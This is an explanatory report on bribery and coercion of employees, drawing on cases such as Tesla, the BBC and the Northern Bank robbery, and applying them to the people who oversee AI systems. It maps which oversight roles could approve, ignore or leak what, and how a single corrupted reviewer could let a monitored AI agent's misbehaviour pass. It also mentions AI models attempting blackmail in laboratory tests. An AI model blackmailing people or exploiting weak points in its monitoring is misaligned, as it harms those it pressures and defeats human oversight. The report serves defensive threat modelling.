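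### CrowdStrike and two cases from 2026

CrowdStrike, an American security company, fired an employee in autumn 2025 for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders. Flashpoint lists what appears to be the same case without naming the company, and identifies the recipients as a hacking group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Hackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the network. The hackers are the only source for that figure. CrowdStrike said that an internal investigation had identified him and that its systems were never compromised.

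The American cases from 2026 are less clearly examples of bribery. In September, US authorities accused a former employee of a financial institution of helping to steal nearly $1 million. According to Flashpoint, she allegedly obtained customer details that let others link the victims' bank accounts to cryptocurrency accounts. She may have been a partner in the alleged fraud rather than someone an outsider bribed.

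In October a court sentenced a Los Angeles cryptocurrency businessman to more than six years in prison. He had enlisted sheriff's deputies to harass his enemies and had separately stolen from Meta, according to Law360's *Crypto 'Godfather' Who Hired Cops To Extort Gets 6.5 Years*. He mainly wanted the deputies' authority over other people. Someone who can buy that kind of help can use it to threaten people who refuse bribes.

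### Two people who refused

In 2020 a Russian visitor, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada $500,000, and later $1 million, to put malicious software on the company's network. According to US prosecutors, his group planned to copy Tesla's data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. The employee reported the offer to Tesla, which told the FBI. The employee then kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents gathered evidence. They arrested him that August, and Tesla lost no data. He pleaded guilty the following year and received a sentence of time served.

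Joe Tidy, a cybersecurity reporter at the BBC, says that in July 2025 he received a private message from someone claiming to represent Medusa, a gang that steals or locks companies' data and demands a ransom. The sender offered him 15% of any ransom, and later 25%, for access to the BBC's network through his laptop. Tidy told a senior editor and kept talking to the sender to learn how such offers work. When he began to stall, his phone filled with requests to approve logins to his account, evidently sent in the hope that he would accept one by mistake. He called the BBC's security team, which disconnected him from its systems as a precaution.

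A failed bribe may not end the attack. The people who approached Tidy then tried to get into his account without his help, and they could also have approached one of his colleagues. If an employee reports the offer early, the employer has time to prepare for both.

### Sums paid, damage done and reasons for refusing

| Person approached | Money | Known damage | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
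| Coinbase's support agents | $200 a photograph, allegedly | $311.2 million in cash costs in 2025 | Monitoring caught individuals, and an extortion email revealed the campaign |
| C&M Software's IT worker | About $2,700 | About $97 million from one client, and more from others | Another bank phoned about a transfer |
| CrowdStrike's employee | $25,000, according to hackers | Screenshots published | Internal investigation |
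| Tesla's employee | $1 million offered | None | The employee reported it |
| The BBC's reporter | 25% of a ransom offered | None | The reporter told an editor |

The loss to BMP was about 36,000 times the bribe. No total is available for the Coinbase bribes, but even if the hackers had paid $200 for each of the 69,000 customers, they would have spent about $14 million, less than a twentieth of what the theft cost Coinbase in 2025. The people bribed in these two cases had junior jobs, so employers should judge a person's importance to an attacker by what that person's access leads to, rather than by salary or seniority.

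These ratios exaggerate the attackers' profit. Coinbase's costs include lawyers' fees, which didn't go to the attackers, and the Brazilian gang had to find accounts to receive the money and turn it into cryptocurrency before someone froze it. The ratios also come from successful attacks that became famous because the losses were so large. Attackers presumably sometimes pay for access that turns out to be useless. The bribe an attacker is willing to pay depends on how much they expect to keep, and the bribe an employee will accept depends partly on the risk of getting caught.

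The people who refused bribes were offered much more than those who accepted. Sergio Garcia, a cryptocurrency investigator whom Weiss and Roberts interviewed, says support agents are susceptible because their wages are low. That is plausible in Indore, where $200 was a lot of money. But low wages wouldn't explain much about the refusal at Tesla, since $1 million would have been a fortune to most factory employees too.

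The nature of the request may be part of the answer. Support agents open customer records as part of their normal work, so photographing one must feel like a small step, whereas installing malware on an employer's network is clearly a serious crime. The C&M worker's case fits this explanation, because he was first paid for a password and was asked to enter commands two months later, when he already had something to hide. A huge offer may also frighten people, since it suggests that whoever is making it has a lot at stake.

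Having somebody safe to tell probably also mattered. Tesla took its employee's report seriously, and Tidy had an editor he could speak to before he replied. An outsourced agent in Indore would normally report to a team leader, but the complaint against TaskUs alleges that some team leaders were part of the scheme. If so, an honest agent who followed the usual procedure might have reported the bribe to someone who was taking bribes. A reporting channel that bypasses the immediate manager and is open to contractors would avoid this.

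Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the two refusals are unusual. Tidy had a professional interest in the offer as a story. Unreported refusals and unnoticed bribes are missing from the record. The cases show that some people turn down very large sums, but not how many would.

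## How threatened employees give attackers access and information

Threats may work on people who would refuse a bribe, such as the Tesla employee who turned down a million dollars, because defying a threat can have far worse consequences than giving up the money. A threatened employee can give an attacker the same access and information as a bribed one, but the attacker controls the employee with a threat instead of a payment. This affects how long the attack lasts and whether the employer ever hears about it.

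### Four kinds of pressure

The most direct form of coercion is violence. A gang may attack the employee, or hold the employee's partner or child hostage while the employee goes to work. This works on almost anyone, but someone has to commit a serious crime near the victim, or at least convince the victim that they would.

Blackmail, the threat to expose a secret, can be done from a distance, and even AI models have attempted it in laboratory tests. The best-known espionage case is that of John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow. In the mid-1950s Soviet agents photographed him having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain, and threatened to expose him. He passed them naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. He also took their money and lived visibly beyond his salary, so fear of exposure was no longer his only motive.

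Attackers can also threaten a person's job or legal status. Someone who has bribed an employee can threaten to tell the employer. A government can threaten an employee with prison, a travel ban or the loss of a passport.

Finally, a state may pressure an employee through relatives. It can arrest a parent within its borders to influence an employee who lives abroad, where its police have no power. Guards at the employee's office can't prevent this, and the employer may have no way to protect the parent.

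### How coercion differs from bribery for a defender

A threatened employee, unlike a bribed one, may want to signal for help, but reporting a threat is frightening. The attacker may have said that a hostage will die if the police appear. Once the employee has complied, they have also done something that looks like a crime and may doubt that anyone will believe their explanation. Employers and prosecutors can cause this second fear even if the attacker does nothing to encourage it.

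Attacks also differ in how long they last. A gang holding hostages wants to finish within a day or so, before somebody notices that a family is missing. Afterwards the loss is obvious, and the employee can usually tell others what happened. A state can keep an employee's relative within reach for decades, while the employee comes to work and appears to behave normally. Each time the employee complies, the attacker also gains another secret to threaten them with.

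### Tiger kidnappings of bank staff

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals take a hostage to make somebody else commit a crime for them. The name comes from the way they watch their victims beforehand, as a tiger stalks its prey. Banks are natural targets because a few employees can open a vault that a gang would struggle to break into.

In December 2004 a gang used this method to steal £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. On the Sunday evening, men posing as police officers got into the home of a bank official, Kevin McMullan, by telling him that a relative had died in a road accident, according to The Independent's *Bank robbers posed as police to fool families*. They then put a gun to his head, tied him up and drove his wife away blindfolded. The gang had also abducted his junior colleague, Chris Ward, from a house in west Belfast, where Ward's family remained hostage.

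On Monday both men went to work as usual, carrying mobile phones the gang had given them. Ward took about £1 million out of the building in a bag, apparently as a trial run. The two men told the security staff that they were moving rubbish, and after closing time they wheeled crates of banknotes to the loading bay. A van collected the crates in two trips. The gang left McMullan's wife in a forest, where she developed hypothermia. Ward called the police at eleven that night.

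The Independent reported from the later trial that McMullan and Ward held the keys to the vault. The bank may have divided access between two people so that no single person could be forced to open it. If so, the gang got around this by taking both employees' families hostage, which required more men, two houses and better information. The official report, extracts of which appear in The Irish Times' *International Monitoring Commission*, attributes the robbery to "long and careful planning".

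The police arrested Ward in November 2005, and prosecutors charged him with robbery and false imprisonment. An important part of their case was that he had somehow helped arrange a late change to the staff roster that put him on duty that day. A month into the trial, it emerged that other people could also have known who held the keys, according to The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses*. The prosecution offered no further evidence, and the court acquitted him. His solicitor noted in RTÉ's *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery* that this came almost three years after he was first charged. The police and the British and Irish governments blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement. No court has convicted anyone of the robbery itself.

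It was reasonable to investigate Ward, because gangs do use willing accomplices, and an accomplice would have carried out the same bag and told the guards the same story. But bank employees in Northern Ireland could see what happened to a colleague who complied and then called the police. Some later victims may have kept quiet because of cases like his, though there is no good evidence on how many.

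In Dublin in February 2009, a gang stole €7.6 million from a Bank of Ireland cash centre by coercing one junior employee. They held the 24-year-old's girlfriend and two other people, and forced him to remove the money. Ireland's justice minister criticised the bank for not following "established protocols". Whether or not the criticism was fair, it assumes that a bank can prepare for this kind of attack and shouldn't leave one terrified person to decide whether to comply.

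### Violence against cryptocurrency holders

A cryptocurrency holder can be an even easier target than a bank employee. One person may control millions of dollars from a phone or a hardware wallet (a small device that stores the secret keys) and can transfer the money without a colleague's approval. The transfer is almost immediate and normally can't be reversed. People in the industry call violent or threatening attacks on holders "wrench attacks", after the joke that an attacker can defeat any encryption by hitting the owner with a five-dollar wrench.

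The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that successful violent attacks had taken more than $30 million in 2026 by its mid-year report, compared with $58 million in all of 2025. It warns that 2026 could become the worst year on record (Moyo, 2026, *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers*). That is possible, but if the $30 million covers six months, the same pace would give about $60 million for the year, only slightly more than in 2025. A single large kidnapping could account for that difference.

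These are sums of money, so they show little about how many people criminals attacked. They also leave out failed attacks, however violent. The security company CertiK instead counted incidents and verified 72 for 2025, with losses of about $41 million. The $17 million gap between the two companies' totals for the same year presumably comes from different rules about which cases to include and how to value the loss. The best-known public list, kept by the Bitcoin engineer Jameson Lopp, relies heavily on news reports, so it will miss attacks that victims never made public and is probably more complete for countries with an active press.

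Most of these victims are private investors, but criminals have also targeted people in the industry. In January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, and his partner from their home in central France. They cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a ransom from another Ledger co-founder. Police freed him the next day, and investigators froze most of the cryptocurrency paid to the kidnappers.

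The kidnappers didn't need Balland to be able to pay, because they could use him to pressure someone who could. Having no access to the money also does little to protect a victim if the attackers believe otherwise. A company that requires several people to approve large transfers should therefore say so publicly. A secret rule still protects the money, but it can't discourage kidnappers who don't know about it.

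### Threats to get employees' passwords

In October 2023 Microsoft described a criminal group it calls Octo Tempest, which overlaps with the group better known as Scattered Spider. The members are native English speakers who mostly get into companies by deceiving help-desk staff. Microsoft says that "in rare instances" they phoned or texted particular employees and demanded passwords for company systems, using home addresses, relatives' names and threats of violence to pressure them.

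Callers can use the same research to impersonate employees and to threaten them. As Risky Business pointed out, the group used personal details gathered earlier to make its threats believable. A caller who knows where an employee's children live may be thousands of miles away and have no intention of going there, but the employee can't check that during the call. Such a bluff mixes deception with coercion, but for a defender it counts as coercion because the employee knows that giving up the password is wrong.

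Microsoft doesn't report how many threats there were or how many employees complied. "Rare" also describes only one group's attacks as seen by one company, so it is a poor basis for estimating the risk elsewhere. The group's later threats had other aims. Microsoft saw its members join and record calls during incidents, and taunt or threaten the people trying to remove them from the network. Microsoft advises defenders to use a separate communication channel that the intruders can't reach.

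American prosecutors charged five alleged members of Scattered Spider in November 2024, and a court sentenced one of them, Noah Urban, to ten years in prison in August 2025. The charges were for phishing and stealing phone numbers, not for threatening employees. Some people from the same loose network seem to have later formed Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, the group that received screenshots from the CrowdStrike employee. In February 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that this group was trying to make companies pay ransoms by threatening executives and their families and making false emergency calls that sent armed police to their homes.

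This network has deceived, bribed and threatened people. If a company makes its help desk harder to fool, the network may become more likely to bribe or threaten staff instead.

### Relatives under a government's control

In January 2012, Iranian security forces raided the Tehran home of a relative of a BBC Persian employee and took the relative to Evin prison. Within hours, a man who claimed to be the relative's interrogator contacted the employee in London over the internet. He offered to free the relative in return for contacts and sources at the BBC, according to Human Rights Watch (2012).

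An Iranian opposition website, whose report RFE/RL summarised, identified the relative as the employee's sister and the interrogators as Revolutionary Guards. It said the employee had consulted the head of BBC Persian before agreeing to talk to the interrogators. The authorities released the relative on bail after about two weeks. Human Rights Watch did not report whether the employee had told the interrogator anything.

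The employee knew some of the information he wanted and could have given it to him from home without touching a BBC computer. The BBC could not free her sister either. But because she told her manager, the BBC knew what the Iranians were after and could warn the sources at risk. It also exposed the wider campaign in a broadcast on 2 February. There is no way to tell whether the publicity helped the families, and in some cases publicity could make things worse.

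The BBC (2025) described continuing pressure, including interrogations, travel bans, confiscated passports and threats to seize relatives' property. Doughty Street Chambers' *BBC World Service files urgent appeal to UN over alarming escalation* adds that Iranian officials stopped relatives returning from holiday, pressed them for information about BBC staff and told them to phone and ask the journalists to quit. The harassment spread to the families of partners and freelancers. Iran has previously denied the allegations and accused the BBC of spreading falsehoods to encourage the government's overthrow, according to BBC News' *BBC accuses Iran of escalating harassment of Persian journalists*.

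Kambiz Hosseini, another Iranian journalist, testified similarly in court in October 2026. He said the authorities would take his parents to a police station to pressure him to go off air, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iranian journalist allegedly targeted by Iranian spies claims family was harassed* (2026).

An attacker who wants an employee to stop looking at something may only demand that they quit. Such a demand is easy to overlook as a security problem because it produces no stolen file or suspicious approval, and people resign for many reasons.

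Governments can also try to coerce a person into getting access they don't yet have. Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe, a British-Iranian charity worker, spent years in detention in Iran. Her husband says interrogators offered to free her if she would spy on Small Media, a London consultancy, and on Britain's Department for International Development, Peachey reports in *BBC feud inspired Iranian spy plan*. She had briefly been a colleague of Small Media's founder but worked for neither organization, so a list of people with current access would not have included her.

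### When the employer gives in

In September 2021, Russian security agents visited the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her that she would go to prison unless the company removed an opposition voting app within 24 hours. Google moved her to a hotel, but the agents found her there and repeated the threat. Google removed the app within hours. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience, according to a Washington Post investigation recounted in *The New Iron Curtain* by Soldatov and Borogan. Both companies removed the app on 17 September, as voting in parliamentary elections began (Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*).

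The agents needed an executive whose employer would delete the app to keep her out of prison, whether or not she could delete it herself. Restricting her access to the app store would therefore not have protected her or the app. Requiring a second person's approval would not have helped either, because everyone with authority could see the same danger and approve the removal.

Google might have been in a better position if it had moved staff out of Russia before the dispute became serious. Russia had made that harder by ordering 13 of the world's largest technology companies to keep employees in the country, where the authorities could arrest them, according to *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork for crackdown* (Miller and Menn, 2022).

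### A spy who claimed that China had threatened his family

A South Korean military intelligence employee surnamed Cheon travelled to Yanji, in north-east China, in April 2017 to meet his contacts. Chinese officials detained him at the airport. He later told investigators that the officials had offered him his family's safety in exchange for working for Chinese intelligence, according to Daum's *Official accused of leaking info on secret agents confesses to working*.

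He then leaked 30 items, according to The Financial News' *20-year prison sentence finalized for Defense Intelligence civilian employee* (2026). He asked for money 40 times and received 162 million won, or about $120,000. The leaks included a list of undercover agents. Some of the agents reportedly hurried home in fear for their lives, abandoning networks that had taken years to build, according to the South China Morning Post. The leak was discovered by accident when South Korean hackers found the file on the computer of a suspected informant for North Korea.

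The military court rejected Cheon's claim of duress. It found no evidence of threats against his family and thought his repeated demands for money made the claim hard to believe, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Military Intelligence Civilian Employee Who Leaked Secret Agent List Sentenced*. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his 20-year sentence in January 2026.

His demands for money are good evidence that he was a willing seller by then. They are weaker evidence about what happened at the airport, since someone can start spying out of fear and continue for profit, as Vassall seems to have done. The public record doesn't settle whether he was threatened there. A threat made in a Chinese interrogation room would leave few traces in Seoul, and anyone caught selling secrets has an obvious reason to invent one.

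For an employer, Cheon's detention may matter more than his motive. He was detained in 2017, but the earliest leaks prosecutors could confirm date from June 2022. If he had reported being detained and approached, his employer could have moved him to work with less sensitive information, perhaps before he did much harm.

### What the attackers needed their victims to do

| Person threatened | What the attacker wanted | Could the person do it alone? | How long the pressure lasted |
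| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Bank's officials | Cash from the vault | Probably not, so the gang took both | About a day |
| Bank of Ireland's employee | Cash from the cash centre | Apparently | Overnight |
| Cryptocurrency holders | A transfer | Often | Usually hours or days |
| Octo Tempest's targets | A password | Yes | Perhaps only a phone call |
| BBC Persian's employee | Contacts and sources | Yes | About two weeks |
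| Google's executive | Removal of an app | No, but her employer could | About a day |
| South Korea's intelligence employee | Secret documents | Yes | Years, if his claim is true |

The violent criminals mostly needed something the victim could do at once. Holding hostages gets riskier the longer it lasts, so a vault or wallet with a time delay is a less attractive target. A delay would have done little to stop the interrogator in Tehran, who could wait, and nothing to stop an intelligence service prepared to run a source for years.

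Requiring two people to act together has a more mixed record. It blocks an attacker who has found only one suitable victim, and it complicates a kidnapping even when it doesn't prevent it. It protects information less well, because one person can often remember a name or photograph a page, whatever approvals the computer system requires.

### The cases that nobody reports

These cases are a skewed sample. A bank can't easily hide the loss of £26.5 million, but when an employee reads out a few names under threat, nothing goes missing. The BBC cases are public because staff spoke up and a large news organisation decided to publicise them. At a small company, a frightened employee might say nothing, and the company might not publicise the case. Cryptocurrency holders may avoid the police because they don't want to advertise their wealth, or because they haven't paid tax on it.

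Blackmail is probably the most under-reported form of coercion, because victims who report it have to reveal their secret or at least admit to having one. That would explain why the clearest case here is more than sixty years old, although blackmail over sexuality may also have become less effective in countries where the law and attitudes have changed. Reported cases may therefore make coercion look more violent and quicker than it is.

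Coercion can also be overreported. People caught taking bribes can claim that someone threatened them, and some alleged robberies turn out to be staged. An employer who believed every such claim would give corrupt staff an easy excuse, but rejecting them all would repeat what happened to Chris Ward. Phone records and the timing of payments can help distinguish real threats from false claims. An early report can also help, because it is much harder to dismiss as an excuse than a story that first appears after an arrest.

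## Which people oversee AI and what a bribed or threatened one could do

To protect its overseers, an employer has to know who they are and what each could do for an attacker. Ditz and colleagues offer a method for this in a revised version of their 2025 paper. They originally listed attacks one by one, but in the revision they build a threat model by mapping the system, going through the threats to it, and choosing countermeasures.

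Their worked example is an eye clinic. A scanner takes images of a patient's retina, and an AI system suggests a diagnosis and a treatment. A doctor checks the suggestions, which makes the doctor the overseer.

### The data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows the parts of a system and the information that passes between them. The one for human oversight has six parts, which in the clinic are:

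- the users, who are the patients and also the doctors;
- the AI system, including the scanner and the storage for its images;
- the oversight personnel, who are the doctors again;
- the oversight IT system, meaning the hardware and software that doctors use to examine the AI's output;
- the superiors, usually a chief physician and a business director;
- the external advisory board, which stands for the outside bodies that supervise clinics and sometimes issue binding guidelines.

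The AI system sends its findings to the doctor, who can ask it for more data and choose how the oversight IT system displays the images. Patients describe their symptoms to the doctor without the AI's involvement, which is a valuable check. The doctor reports to the superiors and takes instructions from them. The advisory board sends guidelines to the doctor, but in the clinic example the doctor sends nothing back. A doctor who wanted to report a bribe would therefore have to go through a superior, which wouldn't help if the superior were also taking bribes.

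Ditz and colleagues also mark five privilege boundaries, places where information passes between parts of the system that have different rights. A login screen is a familiar example. Security teams concentrate on these boundaries because an outsider normally has to cross one to do any harm, but a bribed doctor routinely crosses them with a valid password.

In the model, the clinic also has up to five entry points for an attacker: the patient sitting at the scanner, the scanner's controls, the doctor's login, the doctor's superiors, and the network. The main exit point is the transfer of records to other medical systems. The superiors may matter most for bribery, because someone who controls a chief physician can steer every doctor in the department through ordinary work instructions.

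Finally, nine assets need protection. Two are the overseers' login details and the users' data. Three are the standard aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four are the conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Few security teams would think to list an employee's intentions as an asset, but doing so at least makes somebody ask how an attacker could damage them.

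### The six STRIDE categories

The second step uses STRIDE, the checklist of six kinds of threat. This table gives the definitions Ditz and colleagues use, their clinic examples, and the conditions for effective oversight they think each threat puts at risk.

| Category | Definition | Example in the clinic | Conditions at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Getting and using someone's credentials without permission | An email that imitates the IT department gets a doctor's password | Self-control |
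| Tampering | Maliciously modifying a system | A patient wears contact lenses that change how the AI behaves | Epistemic access |
| Repudiation | Performing prohibited operations within an IT system | A patient plugs a malicious device into the doctor's computer | All four |
| Information disclosure | Reading files or data in transit without permission | A patient left alone with the computer copies records | None |
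| Denial of service | Denying access to valid users | An attack on the network leaves the scanner working but prevents effective oversight | Epistemic access, causal power |
| Elevation of privilege | Increasing one's own rights in a system | Malware on the AI system opens files that the system could not normally read | Causal power |

The attacker is an outsider in all six examples, and the clinic's staff are at worst careless.

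### Why bribery and coercion come under repudiation

STRIDE has no category for corrupt staff, so Ditz and colleagues classed them under repudiation, which normally means denying that one did something. Other categories fit less well. A bribed doctor uses their own password, so there is no spoofing. They might not modify anything, so there may be no tampering, and they already have all the rights they need, so there is no elevation of privilege. But they do perform a prohibited operation, such as approving a diagnosis they know to be wrong, and that fits the definition of repudiation in the table.

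A common version of that definition adds that the system can't trace the operation to anyone. This part fits badly, because the clinic's log shows which doctor approved the diagnosis. The doctor will readily admit to approving it but deny the real reason. The usual remedy for repudiation is a log that nobody can alter, which would prove who approved the diagnosis but not why.

The clinic example doesn't help much either. The malicious device has nothing to do with a bribe, and the paper calls plugging it in a successful "tampering attack". If the paper confuses two of its own model's categories, a busy security team probably will too.

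The paper's summary table lists intentions that fit bribery only beside repudiation. A team that treated repudiation as a matter of good record-keeping would therefore miss the table's only prompt to consider bribery.

The summary table also omits superiors and the advisory board from the parts that repudiation affects, listing only the AI system, the overseers and their IT system. Superiors and board members appear only as people an attacker might impersonate, but they can take bribes too. Availability is the one asset missing from the repudiation row, although an attacker could bribe a doctor to switch off a working system, perhaps to help a company that sells a competing one. Anyone using the model should probably add superiors, the advisory board and availability to that row.

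### What a threat changes and what a bribe changes

In the 2025 version, Ditz and colleagues link coercion to self-control and bribery to fitting intentions, because a threatened overseer still wants to do the job properly and a bribed one no longer does. If that is right, the two should behave differently in situations the attacker's instructions don't cover. A threatened doctor will do only what the attacker demanded and might quietly suggest that the patient get a second opinion, while one paid per patient will look for more patients. This is a reason to expect a bribe to do more damage than a threat over the same period, though there seem to be no data on it.

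### What the revision gains and loses

The 2025 version gives bribery and coercion separate headings but doesn't show where in an organisation they would occur. The revision does show this, but it makes the two attacks less prominent by treating them as part of one category. Its summary table also adds red teaming to the defences for that category, whereas the 2025 version reserved it for technical attacks.

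The older version better explains what a corrupt overseer can do to colleagues. Its table links bribery only to fitting intentions, which is right for the person who takes the money. A separate entry on insider threats, which lists bribery and coercion among their causes, covers the effects on the rest of the team. An insider can falsify monitoring data or delete documentation, so that colleagues no longer know what the AI system is doing. They can also rewrite the policy on malfunctions, or move staff away from oversight until too few remain to step in. A manager could create a "culture of fear" in which honest people stop raising problems.

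The revision lists all four conditions beside repudiation, which allows for this kind of damage but doesn't separate it from the damage to the bribed person. The difference matters when estimating harm because a malicious reviewer affects the cases that reach that reviewer, while one who can alter the monitoring data affects everybody's cases. A sensible approach is to use the revised diagram to find the exposed people, then go through the older list of insider threats for each of them.

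### A bribe in the eye clinic

Suppose the clinic's AI tends to mistake a harmless change in the retina for a disease that needs regular drug injections into the eye. A supplier of the drug notices and pays a doctor to leave these mistakes uncorrected.

An AI recommends injections for a patient. The doctor looks at the images on the oversight IT system and sees that the recommendation is wrong. The patient also mentions having no trouble seeing, which supports the doctor's reading. The doctor could reject the recommendation with a click but accepts it. The medical report then goes to the chief physician, who sees that the AI and an experienced doctor agree.

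The patient now gets injections that do no good and carry a small risk of serious infection, although nobody has broken into anything. The doctor had the knowledge, power and self-control to prevent the mistake, and only their intentions had changed.

The bribed doctor can also mislead colleagues without touching the monitoring data. The next doctor to see the patient finds a confirmed diagnosis in the file, which may also travel to other hospitals. The clinic's figures show that doctors rarely overrule the AI, so the chief physician might reasonably conclude that it needs less checking.

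It would be worse if the supplier bribed the chief physician instead. The chief could tell every doctor in the department to follow the AI's recommendations "for consistency", which would look like ordinary management. The doctors would still mean well and could still spot the AI's mistakes, but they would no longer have much power to correct them.

A threat could produce the same click. Ditz and colleagues point out that a doctor who both uses and oversees the AI may neglect oversight to avoid exposing their own medical error. They treat this as a conflict of interest, but anyone who learns of the error could also blackmail the doctor by threatening to reveal it.

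Their specific countermeasures for the clinic, a register of approved USB devices and a rule against leaving patients alone with the equipment, would not affect any of this. They also propose spreading oversight across several layers of people, which would help if the layers don't all report to the same chief physician.

### Oversight posts created by new American rules

AI companies have many more kinds of overseer than a clinic does, and new rules are adding to them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an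 independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers.

The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. They have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so an auditor who wanted to hide a problem could do so by delaying the audit.

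Some criminals' accomplices get access by applying for jobs. The hiring deadline could make this easier, because a company that has to fill sensitive posts by the end of the year may be tempted to vet people only after hiring them.

State laws will also give people oversight roles. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Someone at each company will have to decide whether an event is serious enough to report, and an attacker who wanted to hide it would only need that person to call it minor. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a corrupt auditor approves inadequate safeguards, a year could pass before another audit finds the problem.

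The White House's AI task force has told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Any official who handles these reports will know about weaknesses at several competing companies.

These rules should still make corruption harder overall, because an internal team, an auditor or a board could now also catch an attacker who has bribed a reviewer. But that depends on each of them checking the evidence directly. If the auditor reads only the internal team's summary, and the board reads only the auditor's, one corrupt person near the bottom can mislead them all.

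### What each role knows and can do

The table below covers the main roles inside and outside a typical AI company. Duties vary, so an employer should fill in its own version.

| Role | Knows | Can approve | Can ignore | Can leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run-time reviewer | What sets off alerts, and how fast anyone responds | An action that the monitoring system has flagged | A genuine alert | Users' conversations and the alert criteria |
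| Data labeller | The labelling instructions | A harmful answer as a good one | Bad examples in a batch | The instructions and sample data |
| Safety evaluator | A model's dangerous abilities before release | A test result that permits release | A failed or suspicious test | Test questions and unpublished results |
| Internal safety team member | Which controls don't work yet | A repair as complete | A gap in monitoring | A list of unrepaired weaknesses |
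| Incident reporting officer | What went wrong, before the public does | A decision that an incident is minor | A reporting deadline | Details of a weakness that is still open |
| External auditor | The records of one or more companies | A finding that the safeguards work | Missing or altered records | Clients' secrets |
| Regulator | Confidential reports from competing companies | A company's filing | A late or vague report | One company's secrets to another |
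| Board committee member | Summaries of the worst findings | The closing of an issue | Repeated warnings | Plans and problems that could move the share price |
| Executive who can halt a system | The findings and the commercial plans | Release, or continued operation | A recommendation to stop | Release dates and strategy |

The executive has the most power but isn't necessarily the best target. Other people will ask about a decision to halt or release a major model, whereas a reviewer clears alerts all day and usually nobody asks about any of them. The executive is also likely to be richer, so a bribe would have to be larger, although wealth is little protection against a threat to the executive's family.

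Data labellers grade or sort the examples used to train a model. They are easy to overlook because they never work on the running system. One labeller's errors may have little effect among everyone else's labels, especially if several people label each example. But companies often outsource this work to people on low wages, as Coinbase did with customer support, and any damage would appear only months later, in a model that other people oversee.

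Leaks deserve as much attention as bad approvals. A reviewer who wrongly clears an alert helps the attacker once, but an attacker who learns from a reviewer what sets off alerts can use that information until the company changes its criteria, even if the reviewer resigns the next day.

Some people belong on the list even though they aren't overseers. Whoever administers the reviewers' software can change what the reviewers see, and whoever sets the roster decides who is on duty. In the Northern Bank case, the prosecution emphasized a late change to the staff roster.

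### Why a corrupt omission looks like an honest mistake

Much of the harm in the table comes from an overseer ignoring something. Honest overseers also ignore things when they are tired, trust the machine too much, or have many other alerts to read, so deliberate neglect can pass for an honest mistake. A reviewer who deliberately cleared a genuine alert can say that it looked harmless, which is plausible because genuine alerts often do look fairly harmless.

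Counting a reviewer's missed alerts is also unlikely to reveal a bribe. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 genuinely serious alerts a month and misses one in ten of them by honest mistake. That averages four misses a month, but by chance alone, more than a third of months will have five or more. If the reviewer also clears one alert for money, the total rises from about four to about five, which nobody could distinguish from chance. In practice the employer won't know the total, because it learns about a missed alert only if someone checks again or something goes wrong.

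Ditz and colleagues note that staff sometimes neglect oversight or resist procedures because of poor conditions or a lack of recognition, even when no attacker is involved. If a team has tolerated skipped checks for months, another won't stand out. An attacker might also find it easier to recruit someone who is already fed up.

The similarity between honest mistakes and deliberate misses also harms honest staff. An employer that treated every miss as possible corruption would soon suspect the whole team. Reviewers would protect themselves by sending every alert to their superiors, who would eventually stop reading carefully.

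### Six reviewers at an AI company

At a hypothetical AI company, a model works as an agent for business customers, writing software and handling their files. An automated monitor raises an alert when the model does something suspicious, such as copying data to an unfamiliar address. Six reviewers work through the alerts in a shared queue.

Any reviewer can open any alert, read the record of what the model did, and either clear the alert or pass it to a duty manager, who can pause the model. Clearing an alert closes it without a second person's approval, and nobody looks at it again unless a customer complains. The reviewers are competent and reasonably well paid. Each sees 40 serious alerts a month and misses about four.

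An attacker who wants the model's misbehaviour to continue needs the help of only one of the six reviewers. Because the queue is shared, that reviewer can pick out the right alert before a colleague does, rather than waiting for it to arrive. The team already misses about 24 serious alerts a month by accident, so clearing one more on purpose would bring the total to about 25.

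## Who might bribe or threaten AI overseers, and the evidence so far

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone bribing or coercing a person who oversees AI. An attacker might need the help of only one of six reviewers, but would still need enough motive to bribe or threaten that person. Foreign states, criminals, the overseers' own employers and AI systems could all have reasons to try. The evidence about them comes from related cases, expert opinion and experiments.

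The lack of known cases is some evidence that attempts to bribe AI overseers are not yet common. Reviewers who refuse a bribe have little reason to hide it, so if many had refused one, the press would probably have reported at least one case, as it did with Tesla and the BBC. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that no bribe has succeeded, because successful bribes are easy to hide. Many oversight posts are also too new to have much of a record.

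### Why a state or a criminal would want a reviewer's help

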